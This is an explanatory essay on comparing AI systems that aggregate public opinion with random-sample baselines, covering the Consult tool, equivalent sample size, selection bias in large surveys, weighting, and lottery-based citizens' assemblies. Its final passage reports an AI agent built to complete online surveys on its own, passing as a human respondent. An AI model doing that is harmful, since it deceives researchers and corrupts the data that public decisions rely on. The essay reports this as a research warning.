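# Random-sample baselines for AI systems that aggregate human views

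## What does it mean to compare an AI aggregator with a random sample?

An AI aggregator is a system that turns many people's opinions, votes or feedback into one output, which may be a selection of their comments, a summary, an estimate of what the public thinks, or a trained model. Governments, online platforms and AI developers use aggregators because their staff cannot read a hundred thousand comments before a decision is due. A much older method is to pick a few people at random, ask them, and use their answers unchanged. Those answers are the random-sample baseline. Comparing an aggregator with this baseline shows how much, if anything, the aggregator adds to what a random sample already provides.

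Consult, a UK government tool for analysing public consultations, is a convenient example. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reported that officials had used it on more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, whose review of the water sector informed the decision to abolish the regulator Ofwat. According to the government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, sorting those responses into themes took about two hours and £240, plus 22 hours for experts to check the results. Many more consultations will probably be analysed with AI. The UK runs around 500 a year, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an official description of Consult that says it can be used to explore "what the public are saying directly". The tool has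 a waiting list, and a full rollout across departments is planned for 2027, according to the government's sign-up page, *Consult* (2026). The Department for Transport has developed a similar system with the Alan Turing Institute.

The government tested Consult against two groups of human experts who sorted the same responses. The tool agreed with at least one group almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. These figures are not quite comparable, because Consult could match either group but each group could match only the other. F1 scores are a fairer guide. They combine the share of the tool's labels that a reviewer also applied with the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found, and a perfect score is 1. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

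So Consult sorts responses at least as consistently as trained people do. But agreement with human sorters, however close, can't show whether the people who responded think what the country thinks. People choose whether to answer a consultation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias.

Suppose the officials had instead written to 50 adults chosen at random from the whole population, and that all 50 had replied, which is a large assumption. The officials could have read the replies without software. They would have heard far fewer arguments, and any percentages they reported would have been rough. But every adult would have had the same chance of being chosen, and the officials could have worked out beforehand how rough the percentages were likely to be.

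### Four kinds of aggregator and their baselines

The right baseline depends on what the aggregator produces. If it selects statements, the baseline is an equal number of statements drawn at random from the same pool, a comparison that *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) included as a "sanity check". On Remesh, a platform for large online discussions, participants write opinions in their own words and vote on a few of the others' opinions. A model then infers the missing votes, and an algorithm picks a small set of statements to represent the whole discussion. Polis, another deliberation platform, and Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, also use algorithms that favour statements approved by groups that usually disagree.

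Other aggregators write summaries. Consult is close to this type, and a general-purpose language model can go further and condense a thousand comments into a page. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that each act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) offers some evidence about whose views disappear, finding that summaries from every model tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The baseline for a summary is a page of the participants' own comments, drawn at random until the page is full.

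Simulation requires no human participants when the question is asked. Instead, a researcher prompts a language model to answer as a described person would, which makes the model a synthetic respondent. In an example from *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026), the model plays a 37-year-old married man in Tennessee with one child and has to state whether he owns or rents his home. An analyst who collects enough such answers has a simulated public and can use it to estimate how real people would answer. The baseline is a random sample of real people who answer the same question.

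The remaining kind trains a model on feedback. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, pool the comparisons, and adjust the model towards the preferred answers. The best-known form of this preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, object that RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. The output is the model's behaviour towards everyone who uses it, whereas a summary or an estimate only reports opinion. The natural baseline is the same model trained on comparisons from a small, randomly drawn panel.

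An aggregator can start from a random sample rather than be an alternative to it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compares a random sample alone with the same sample plus a language model trained on it.

### Four meanings of "random"

The claim that a system does "worse than random" is hard to interpret without knowing what "random" means, because researchers use the word for at least four procedures.

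One baseline is random guessing, which means picking each available answer with equal probability, without consulting anyone. On a question with four options, such a guess is right a quarter of the time. People who test AI systems on exam questions usually mean this by "chance". Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same type of baseline. They measure how much a trained model benefits a person relative to a coin flip between two options. Their formula subtracts one half from the model's probability of choosing an option, so a model that only flips coins scores zero for everybody.

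Another kind of random sample draws statements from a set of comments or responses. It represents that set, which may be very different from the public. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore studied an extreme case, the UK government's 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), the health department classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent and generated by bots. A random draw of 50 responses from the full set would have contained about 38 of these. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on the study, says that 81.3 per cent of all responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, but that 79.6 per cent of respondents favoured restrictions once the flagged responses were removed. (Maani and Gilmore could not check the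 department's classification independently.) The bots had ticked boxes and written no text, so a system that read only the written comments would have missed them. A lottery among the country's adults would have excluded them by design, because bots are not in the population it draws from. It would also have dealt with a problem that removing the bots does not fix, which is that the remaining 27,921 respondents were volunteers.

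Random selection can also mean random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one person and that person's favourite option becomes the outcome. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) defines the rule as selecting a uniformly random voter's top choice. If 60 per cent of people want option A and 40 per cent want option B, B has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Theorists still take the rule seriously. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for instance, prove that nobody can gain under it by misreporting a preference. Their work includes both random dictatorship and a coin flip, which behave very differently. If there are two options and everyone wants the same one, random dictatorship always chooses it, while a coin flip chooses it half the time.

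Finally, a lottery can select a panel. The panel may simply answer a survey, and the share of members who say yes is then an estimate of the share in the population. It may also meet, discuss and recommend or decide something. Using a lottery to fill such a body is called sortition. Adding members makes a panel much more likely to side with the majority of the population. On the same 60/40 question, a random panel of 51 that votes by majority will side with the larger group about 93 times in 100.

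The relevant baseline for an AI aggregator is a random sample of people or of their statements. An aggregator may do much better than guessing and still do worse than this baseline, which uses fewer people and no model.

### How wrong a random sample is likely to be

A simple random sample is one in which every group of a given size is equally likely to be selected. Its great advantage is that we can calculate its likely error without knowing anything about the people in it.

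Take a yes/no question and let p be the share of the population that would answer yes. Code each yes as 1 and each no as 0. The average squared distance between one randomly chosen answer and p is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p is 0.6. Averaging n independent answers divides that quantity by n, and the square root brings it back to the original scale:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical gap between the sample's share and the true share. In large samples, about two-thirds of results fall within one standard error of the true share and about 95 per cent fall within two. For a question that splits the public 60/40, the standard error is 15.5 percentage points with 10 people, 4.9 points with 100 and 1.5 points with 1,000. For the 50 people in the imagined water survey, it is 6.9 points, so a true figure of 60 per cent could easily come out as 53 or 67.

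Halving the error of a random sample takes four times as many people. The size of the population hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so fifty people drawn at random give about as precise an estimate for a city as for a country.

The formula covers only the error that comes from choosing people at random. If some of the people chosen refuse to answer or misunderstand the question, the true error will be larger.

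### Equivalent sample size

The same arithmetic can run backwards. Suppose that an aggregator estimates the share of people who would say yes, and that a later and much better survey reveals how far off it was. One can then ask how many random people would have produced an error of that size. The answer is the aggregator's equivalent sample size, defined as the size of the simple random sample whose expected squared error equals the aggregator's own:

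equivalent sample size = p(1 − p) / mean squared error

An aggregator with a typical error of 8 points on 60/40 questions has a mean squared error of 0.08², or 0.0064. Dividing 0.24, the variance of one random person's answer, by 0.0064 gives 37.5, so the system is about as accurate as a random sample of 38 people. Surveys of real people can also have errors this large. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found a median error of 9.8 points for adults under 60 among 34 German surveys of COVID-19 vaccination.

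| Typical error of the aggregator | Equivalent sample size, 60/40 question | Equivalent sample size, 90/10 question |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 11 | 4 |
| 10 points | 24 | 9 |
| 8 points | 38 | 14 |
| 5 points | 96 | 36 |
| 2 points | 600 | 225 |

"Typical error" here is the square root of the mean squared error, so large errors count disproportionately. A system that is off by 2 points on nine questions and by 24 points on a tenth has almost the same typical error as one that is off by 8 points on all ten, although its average absolute error is only about half as large.

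The formula does not include the number of responses that went into the aggregator. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give an example in which 60 per cent of a simulated public say yes when the true figure is 40 per cent. An analyst could generate 10,000 synthetic answers and calculate a standard error of half a percentage point, but the estimate would still be 20 percentage points too high. By the definition above, it would be worth six people.

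The table also shows that an equivalent sample size depends on the question as well as the aggregator. On a 90/10 question most people agree, so each random person is more informative, and an error of 8 points corresponds to a random sample of only 14 people. A system that reports an even split on every question, without consulting anyone, will be 10 points out on a 60/40 question and so earn an equivalent sample size of 24. If it also answers a 90/10 question, averaging p(1 − p) and the squared error over the two questions reduces its equivalent sample size to about two. A score from one fairly evenly divided question is therefore weak evidence, and a trial needs a range of questions, including lopsided ones.

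The idea predates language models. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, examined how useful game theory's predictions were, given that enough data would show any of them to be false. They had pairs of people play randomly generated two-player games, then asked how many earlier pairs one would have to observe before the average of their behaviour predicted a new pair as well as the theory did. They called this the equivalent number of observations. Over the first 100 rounds, it was less than one for the standard equilibrium prediction and about 37 for simple models of learning from reward. Their formula divides the variance between players by the amount by which the model's squared error exceeds that variance, and for yes/no answers it reduces to the formula given above.

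Two recent measures have similar names but measure different quantities, so the meaning of a claim that a model is "worth 600 people" depends heavily on which measure is used. Gao and colleagues also use the term "equivalent sample size", but they compare the language model with a machine-learning algorithm that predicts each individual's answer from personal details, and they count the training observations the algorithm needs to match the language model. The count is about 20 for hourly wages and 600 for home ownership. Huang and colleagues look for the largest number of synthetic answers that an analyst can use before the resulting confidence interval misses the truth too often.

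The formula applies only to estimates of a share. A set of selected comments or a trained model doesn't estimate a share, so it has to be compared with a random draw on some other score. For selected comments, that score could be the number of participants who approve of none of them.

### The basic case and the basic worry

A random sample has several attractions as a baseline. Fifty interviews cost little compared with a national consultation, though not compared with the £240 it took to run Consult. Random selection favours no group, anyone can understand it, and its error is known in advance. Few aggregators have an error that is known in advance, and collecting more responses does not provide one. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues showed in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* that a larger sample shrinks the stated uncertainty while magnifying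 the effect of any bias.

A small random sample is noisy and may not suit the consultation's purpose. A view held by 2 per cent of the public will be missing from more than a third of random samples of 50. And if a consultation is meant to collect evidence and arguments, it hardly matters how many people share them. An engineer's warning about a particular reservoir is just as useful if it comes from only one respondent in 50,000. The water commission's team seems to have seen collecting evidence and arguments as part of its task, since it also reviewed the stakeholders' responses by hand.

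## How can 250,000 survey responses be worth no more than ten random people?

Researchers can seldom check a survey against the true answer, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of first doses from state and local offices into a national figure. Bradley and colleagues compared this figure with the results of three online surveys that ran between January and May 2021.

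The largest survey was Delphi–Facebook, which Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook. It invited people through their Facebook news feeds and drew about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse contacted households by text and email and drew about 75,000 responses per wave. The third survey, by the news outlet Axios and the polling company Ipsos, drew only about 1,000 responses per wave. Its respondents came from a standing panel that Ipsos had recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, and Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to members who had none.

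| Survey | Responses | Error, mid-May 2021 | Error if the CDC's count was up to 5 per cent out | Equivalent sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 14 to 20 points | 9 |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points | 11 to 17 points | 13 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | 1 to 7 points | 141 |

According to the Harvard Gazette's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’*, Delphi–Facebook put vaccine uptake at 70 per cent by the end of May, when the CDC's figure was 53 per cent. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula to each survey's error, with p at 0.53. These estimates are rough because a single week's error may be partly luck. Bradley and colleagues did a fuller calculation that accounts for the survey's weights and found that Delphi–Facebook was worth fewer than ten randomly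 chosen people in April.

Axios–Ipsos did much better, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. This was mainly because of how Ipsos found its respondents. Before any adjustment, their education levels resembled those of American adults, whereas Delphi–Facebook had far too few people without a college degree and about half the proper share of Black respondents. Both groups were less likely to have been vaccinated. The small size of Axios–Ipsos does not explain its accuracy, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official count.

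### Where the error comes from

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, set out an identity that splits the error of any sample average into three factors:

estimate − truth = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that answered the survey, and σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population, which for a yes/no question is √(p(1 − p)). The correlation between taking part and the answer a person would give, measured across the whole population, is ρ. If people who would say yes are more likely to take part, ρ is positive and the estimate is too high.

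The identity follows from a little algebra. Give every adult two numbers: X, which is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and R, which is 1 if the survey has that person's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The population average of R is f. Multiplying X by R removes everyone who did not answer, so the survey's estimate equals the population average of RX divided by f. Subtracting the true average of X gives:

estimate − truth = (average of RX − average of R × average of X)/f

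The expression in brackets is the covariance of R and X, which by definition is ρ times their standard deviations. X has standard deviation σ, and R has standard deviation √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the identity.

The identity holds however the sample was collected, whether through a lottery, a Facebook survey or a pile of letters, as long as the recorded answers are true.

To get the equivalent sample size, square the error and set it equal to σ²/m, the expected squared error of a simple random sample of m people from a large population. The σ² cancels, which leaves:

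m = f/((1 − f) × ρ²)

If 250,000 of the roughly 255 million adults in the United States respond and the correlation is 0.01, then f/(1 − f) is about 1/1,019 and ρ² is 1/10,000, so m is 10,000/1,019, or about 9.8. On an evenly divided question, the error is 0.01 × 31.9 × 0.5, or about 16 percentage points.

A correlation of 0.01 sounds too small to matter. It is small mainly because almost nobody took part, so that R is 0 for all but about one adult in a thousand. The response rates are easier to interpret. If 53 per cent of adults have had a vaccine and 70 per cent of 250,000 respondents report one, then about 13 in every 10,000 vaccinated adults answered the survey, against 6 in every 10,000 unvaccinated adults. Vaccinated people were about twice as likely to answer, which is hardly a bizarre difference. (This ignores the survey's weights and any false answers.)

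Random selection prevents this by keeping the correlation tiny. Meng shows that in a simple random sample the expected value of ρ² is 1/(N − 1), where N is the size of the population. For 255 million adults, a typical correlation is therefore about 0.00006. A correlation of 0.01 is 160 times as large, so the error is also 160 times what a random sample of 250,000 would typically produce.

Meng's own examples are more extreme. In data from the 2016 presidential election, the correlation between whether people reported their voting intention and whether they intended to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, reports from 1 per cent of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. If the correlation were 0.05, even answers from half the electorate would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

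The classic case is from 1936, when the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, mailed about ten million postcards asking people how they would vote for president. About 2.3 million came back. According to History Matters, a website on US history, the magazine predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt with 57 per cent of the vote. Roosevelt had about 43 per cent of the two-candidate vote in the poll and 62 per cent in the election, an error of 19 points. By the formula above, the 2.3 million postcards were worth six or seven random voters.

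Textbooks usually blame the mailing list, which came partly from telephone directories and car registrations and so favoured the rich. Lusinchi (2012), in *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, disputed this explanation and pointed to the people who got a card and did not return it. The distinction doesn't affect the identity, because R is 0 both for people who never got a card and for people who didn't return one. But it matters to anyone trying to repair a survey, because a better mailing list would not have made Roosevelt's supporters return their cards.

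### Why the stated uncertainty shrinks around the wrong number

The width of a standard confidence interval depends on the number of responses, but the calculation does not include ρ. An analyst also cannot estimate ρ from the responses alone, because they include no data on people who did not take part.

Suppose that 53 per cent of the public would say yes, but samples average 70 per cent because of who takes part. With ten responses, a typical 95 per cent interval runs from 42 to 98 per cent, which is nearly useless but does contain the true figure. With 100 responses it runs from 61 to 79 per cent and no longer contains the true figure. With 250,000 it runs from 69.8 to 70.2 per cent. The estimate is about 17 points too high on average at every sample size, and the extra responses only make it look more certain. Meng calls this the "Big Data Paradox".

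Collecting more responses in the same way would not have helped much either. If vaccinated people remained twice as likely to answer, a Delphi–Facebook survey of 2.5 million would also have been out by 17 points and worth about nine people. The correlation ρ would have risen to about 0.03. A larger sample does become more valuable in calculations that hold ρ fixed while f grows, but whether ρ stays fixed depends on how people decide to take part. For a voluntary survey with a low response rate, a stable ratio of response rates seems to me the more natural assumption.

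### What the operators of the survey replied

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended the Delphi–Facebook survey, which they had helped design and run. They accepted that it overestimated vaccination, but they had built it to detect sudden rises in symptoms, town by town. A steady bias does little harm to that purpose because it cancels out in week-to-week comparisons.

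The same data can also be used to rank the 50 states by vaccination rate, so that officials can decide where to send help. A random sample of ten or twenty Americans can't rank 50 states. In simulations, matching Delphi–Facebook's ranking took a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021, which was almost its worst week, and between 15,000 and 20,000 by the summer. The survey overestimated uptake across the states, which kept them partly in the right order.

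Their argument about ranking is convincing, and it means that an equivalent sample size depends on how the data are used as well as on the question. Their argument about trends is weaker for vaccination itself. Delphi–Facebook's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast uptake was rising. Bradley and colleagues suggest how this could happen even if nobody's willingness to answer surveys changed. Vaccination depended largely on eligibility at first and later more on personal choice, which may be more closely related to whether someone answers a survey.

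Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that some respondents may have misreported their vaccination status, in which case ρ would no longer measure only who took part. Bradley and colleagues concede this. The objection doesn't affect the equivalent sample size, which depends on the total error, whatever the cause.

### Volunteers, users and raters

Most AI aggregators use input from people who chose to give it. Meng studied surveys, as did Bradley and colleagues, so applying the identity to consultations, deliberation platforms or user feedback is an inference. The correlations below are illustrations rather than measurements.

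The Independent Water Commission received 50,000 responses in a country of roughly 55 million adults, a fraction close to the one Delphi–Facebook reached in a week. If the correlation between responding and favouring some reform were also 0.01, the responses would estimate public support for it about as accurately as a random sample of nine adults. Nobody knows the real correlation. It could be much smaller, but it could easily be larger on a subject that mainly moves angry people to write in.

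Feedback buttons on chatbots raise the same problem. If 80 per cent of users are satisfied with an answer but dissatisfied users are twice as likely to press a button, only 67 per cent of the ratings will be positive. That error makes the ratings as accurate as a random sample of nine users, whether there are ten thousand ratings or ten million. Users are also a self-selected part of the public, as are the paid raters whose comparisons developers use for preference training. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that such biases in human feedback do not vanish as the dataset grows.

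*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) tries to correct for bias in who responds. It starts with a dataset of rated model answers and simulates this bias by selectively deleting ratings. The correction is difficult because many combinations of true quality and response rates fit the remaining ratings equally well. Many complaints may mean a bad model, or a good one whose few unhappy users are vocal. With some outside information about how often people respond, a statistical model recovered the true average quality to within 4 to 13 percentage points. On a question with a 60/40 split, those errors are typical of random samples of 150 and 14 people, respectively. The selection was simulated, so performance on a real platform could be worse.

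### When weighting can rescue a biased sample

Survey researchers have long corrected unbalanced samples by weighting, or counting some respondents more heavily than others. In post-stratification, a common form of weighting, the analyst divides the population into groups whose sizes are known from a census, finds the average answer in each group, and combines the averages in proportion to those sizes.

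Suppose half the public has a degree, and 80 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of everyone else would say yes to a survey question. The true figure is then 60 per cent, but a sample in which four-fifths of respondents are graduates will give 72 per cent. Post-stratification gives each group half the weight, which returns the estimate to 60. This also makes it less precise, because the answers of a few non-graduates now count for a lot, but the loss is worth accepting if it removes a 12-point bias. In this example, 1,000 weighted responses are about as precise as 640 unweighted ones.

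Weighting works only if, within each group, people's answers are unrelated to whether they take part. If graduates who say yes are more likely to respond than graduates who say no, the average for graduates is wrong, and reweighting the groups won't fix it. Household Pulse had this kind of problem. It weighted by education, race, age and sex, but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Political allegiance and living in a rural area may explain part of the remaining error, but the survey did not weight by either.

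An experiment with the Axios–Ipsos data also suggests that the survey's accuracy came mostly from good recruitment, not weighting. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave using only age and gender, much as Delphi–Facebook did, the estimate was 2 percentage points too high. Delphi–Facebook's estimate for the same period was 11 points too high.

The *Literary Digest* could have weighted its responses too, because it had asked people how they voted in 1932. A worked exercise in a Runestone Academy statistics textbook uses those answers to adjust the poll, which raises Roosevelt's share from 42.9 to 49.7 per cent and the equivalent sample size from six or seven voters to about 16. Past vote explained some of the bias, but among people who had voted for Roosevelt in 1932, those who still backed him were apparently less likely to return the card than those who had turned against him.

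Modelling did much better in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2025), which estimated the 2020 US presidential vote in each state from posts on X, then called Twitter. Cerina and Duch collected accounts that had mentioned Trump or Biden. They gave a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten recent posts from each of 4,459 users and had it guess the user's age, sex, income, education, past vote and current preference. They then used multilevel regression and post-stratification, which estimates opinion in thousands of narrow groups by using information from similar groups, and combined the group estimates into state totals.

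The typical error on the gap between the two parties in a state was 6 points, compared with 5 points for the polling site FiveThirtyEight. Raw state figures from the American National Election Studies, a carefully recruited survey, were off by 17 points, presumably in part because a national sample contains few people from any one state. Applying the same modelling to that survey cut its error to 3 points. Modelling therefore helped a good sample as well as a bad one, and an unadjusted random sample is a weak baseline for estimating results in each of 50 states.

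It is harder to judge how much the posts contributed. The model already had each state's 2016 result, and simply adding the true national swing to those results would have given an error of 3 points, although nobody knows that swing before an election. The posts helped somewhat to predict which states would move more than others, explaining 22 per cent of that variation for the Democrats and over 40 per cent for the Republicans, compared with roughly 60 per cent for FiveThirtyEight.

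A second version of the poll used 30,154 accounts with as few as five posts each. Its error rose to 10 points, and its 90 per cent intervals contained the true gap in only 14 per cent of states, down from 65 per cent with the smaller sample. Having less evidence about each user may partly explain this, but larger self-selected samples also made the intervals less reliable in simulations.

The correction that made the method work also relied on conventional polls. Users of X lean towards one party in ways that age, income and education do not capture, so Cerina and Duch adjusted the model with an estimate of each party's national support, taken from FiveThirtyEight's polling averages. In their simulations, the modelling failed badly on self-selected samples without such a correction. The polls thus supplied the national level of support, and the social media data helped to estimate how it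 varied among the states. An election has dozens of such polls, but a consultation on a new policy usually has none unless somebody first surveys a random sample.

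## Can a fair random sample of the public be drawn?

A random sample of the public is hard to obtain because most people decline the invitation. Courts can compel people to serve on juries, but nobody has to answer a survey or spend several weekends discussing climate policy. If the people who accept differ from those who refuse, the sample suffers from selection bias, just as a consultation does. A defender of AI aggregators could therefore object that the random-sample baseline doesn't exist, and that the choice is between two groups of volunteers.

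Organisers of citizens' assemblies have had to deal with this problem in public. A citizens' assembly is a panel, chosen by sortition, that hears evidence on a policy question, discusses it and makes recommendations. Two such assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion, so it matters who sits on them.

### Two lotteries

Organisers usually hold two lotteries, and the first decides who receives an invitation. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) explains that how well this works depends on a country's records. The Nordic countries have central population registers, so organisers there can easily give every resident the same chance. The UK and the US have no register, so organisers write to random households on postal lists, which under-represent rural areas and Hispanic and non-English-speaking households, among others.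 In Germany, each municipality keeps its own register and has to grant access separately. The organisers of a German assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident an equal chance of getting one. Gölz and colleagues show that a lottery can meet all these conditions. The result is not a simple random sample, because two people from the same town are more likely to both receive letters than two people from different towns.

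The people who accept form a pool of volunteers. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports typical response rates of 2 to 5 per cent, so 20,000 letters produce between 400 and 1,000 volunteers, among whom graduates are usually overrepresented. The second lottery draws the panel from this pool, subject to quotas. A quota might require a panel of 40 to include between 19 and 21 women, and organisers set others for age, education and anything else that seems relevant.

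Quotas conflict with giving every volunteer an equal chance of selection. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, imagine a 100-person assembly on climate change. Suppose 18 per cent of the public are "not very concerned" about it, but only 5 per cent of a pool of 1,000 volunteers are. A simple lottery would seat about five of them. A quota of 16 to 20 would correct this, but if the panel includes 18, each of the 50 unconcerned volunteers has a 36 per cent chance of a seat, compared with about 9 per cent for each of the other 950.

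The quota is less unfair than it looks because it makes up for differences in willingness to volunteer, much as weighting does in a survey. Suppose the pool came from 20,000 letters. About 3,600 went to unconcerned people, of whom 50 volunteered, and 16,400 went to everyone else, of whom 950 volunteered. With 18 seats for the unconcerned and 82 for the rest, letter recipients in both groups had on average a 0.5 per cent chance of a seat.

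### How LEXIMIN chooses a panel

Many different lotteries can satisfy the same quotas, and some treat volunteers much more equally than others. Political theorists regard equal chances as a central advantage of sortition, and some of the guarantees about panels' decisions that Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) prove in *Can a Few Decide for Many?* depend on them. Older selection methods filled the seats one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. Nobody controlled the individual chances that resulted. Flanigan and colleagues developed an alternative called LEXIMIN, which works as follows:

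1. List every panel that meets the quotas.
2. Consider all possible lotteries over those panels, and keep the ones that make the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible.
3. Among these, keep the ones that make the second-lowest chance as high as possible, then the third-lowest, and so on.
4. Draw a panel using the lottery that remains.

Suppose eight people volunteer for a panel of two. The quotas require one graduate and one non-graduate, and one person under 40 and one older person. Non-graduates are half of the public but only three of the eight volunteers. One of them is young and two are older. Of the five graduates, four are young and one is older. There are nine valid panels. Eight pair a young graduate with an older non-graduate, and one pairs the older graduate with the young non-graduate.

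| Volunteers | Chance each, if all nine panels are equally likely | Chance each under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
| Four young graduates | 22% | 20% |
| Two older non-graduates | 44% | 40% |
| One older graduate | 11% | 20% |
| One young non-graduate | 11% | 20% |

LEXIMIN raises the chance of the unusual pair to 20 per cent. A higher chance would leave the four young graduates less than 80 per cent to share, so at least one of them would fall below 20. The two older non-graduates also share 80 per cent, and the third step gives them 40 each. A split of 60 and 20 would leave the lowest chance overall unchanged, but it would be worse for the one who got 20.

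Listing every valid panel is impossible with real pools, because the number of ways to choose 100 people from 1,000 has 140 digits. The software instead starts with a few valid panels, finds the fairest lottery over them, and searches for the panel that would improve the lottery most. It adds that panel and repeats the process until no panel would improve the lottery, which is then provably the fairest available.

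Flanigan and colleagues tested LEXIMIN on data from ten real assemblies, against a method the UK's Sortition Foundation had used before. In nine of the ten, the older method gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. The largest pool had 1,727 people for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4 per cent. The volunteers least likely to be chosen there had a chance of at most 0.03 per cent under the older method and 2.6 per cent under LEXIMIN. The people the older method left out tended to have several characteristics that were common in the pool.

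Organisers can also hold the final draw in public. The organisers of an assembly in Michigan turned the LEXIMIN lottery into a list of 1,000 numbered panels and picked the number with lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many panels included them. This openness guards against staff ignoring the lottery. In 2017 and 2018, an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections.

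LEXIMIN also has drawbacks, which de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) describe in *Maximally Random Sortition*. Its lottery includes only a few of the valid panels, so some volunteers may almost always be chosen together. It also tends to give a few people very high chances. In at least half of 47 real assemblies, someone was certain or nearly certain to be chosen. Their alternative makes all valid panels equally likely, as in the middle column of the table above. It is easy to explain as drawing a panel from the pool at random, checking the quotas, and starting again if the panel fails. A faster algorithm with the same result selected a panel in 78 of 86 real cases. However, the least favoured volunteer has a lower chance than under LEXIMIN, on average 3.4 per cent instead of 8 per cent in the 47 assemblies.

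Either method could be used to choose the people whose opinions an AI aggregator combines. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), for instance, uses LEXIMIN to pick a panel of 145 raters for preference training.

### How volunteers differ from everyone else

Like weighting, quotas may not fix the balance of a trait they don't cover. An assembly that recruits by letter will miss people who never open their post, however carefully the organisers balance age and education. It will probably also include few people who distrust the government.

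De Azevedo and Gölz tested part of this problem by removing one category of quotas, such as age, and checking whether panels chosen with the remaining quotas still had the right mix in that category. For a sizable share of categories, LEXIMIN and a similar method had no chance of drawing such a panel. Giving every panel that met the remaining quotas an equal chance worked better. Balancing a panel on some characteristics evidently doesn't guarantee balance on others, and opinions are harder to check than ages because no census records them.

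Organisers can set a quota for an opinion, as in the climate example, but they need to know how common the opinion is. Finding out takes a survey, which some people will also refuse to answer. A quota also gives volunteers a reason to lie about their opinions, and nobody can verify what they say. According to de Azevedo and Gölz, earlier work showed that in a large pool, people who misreport their characteristics can in the worst case raise their chance of selection under LEXIMIN from almost nothing to near certainty.

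*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes volunteer pools as usually "highly self-selected on important demographic and ideological dimensions". Ideological self-selection is hard to measure, but the vaccination surveys give a rough idea of how large it could be. If the errors left after weighting came entirely from who responded, vaccinated people were about 1.8 times as likely as unvaccinated people to end up in the weighted Household Pulse sample, and 1.2 times as likely in the Axios–Ipsos sample.

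Suppose that the public is evenly split on a proposal and that its supporters are 1.8 times as likely as opponents to join an assembly. A panel of 100 would contain 64 supporters on average. Before any discussion, it would reflect public opinion about as accurately as a simple random sample of 11 people, counting both the bias and chance variation. If supporters were 1.2 times as likely to join, the panel would be about as accurate as a random sample of 55. This bias may be larger in assemblies than in surveys because assemblies ask for days of people's time instead of minutes.

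The objection is partly right, because matching the census does not make 100 volunteers a random sample. But nobody can join the pool without a letter from the first lottery, so a campaign group can't fill it with supporters, as it could in an open consultation.

### Answers written by AI

Researchers who can't afford to recruit by post often use online platforms, where people sign up to take surveys for money. These participants aren't a random sample of the public, and some of the answers on these platforms no longer come from people. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself, and argued in 2025 that such agents could threaten the whole method.

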